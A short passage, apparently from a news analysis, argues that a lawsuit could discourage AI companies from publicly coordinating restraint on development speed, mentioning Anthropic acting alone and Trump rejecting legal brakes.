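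The lawsuit could discourage restraint even if it fails. A company that expects its public statements to become evidence may say less about its plans, and rivals can't match a delay they haven't heard about. The company may also prefer to act alone, as Anthropic did in November, and accept the risk that nobody follows. A legal limit on speed would avoid this difficulty, because companies that obey the same law don't need to make agreements with one another. But Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".
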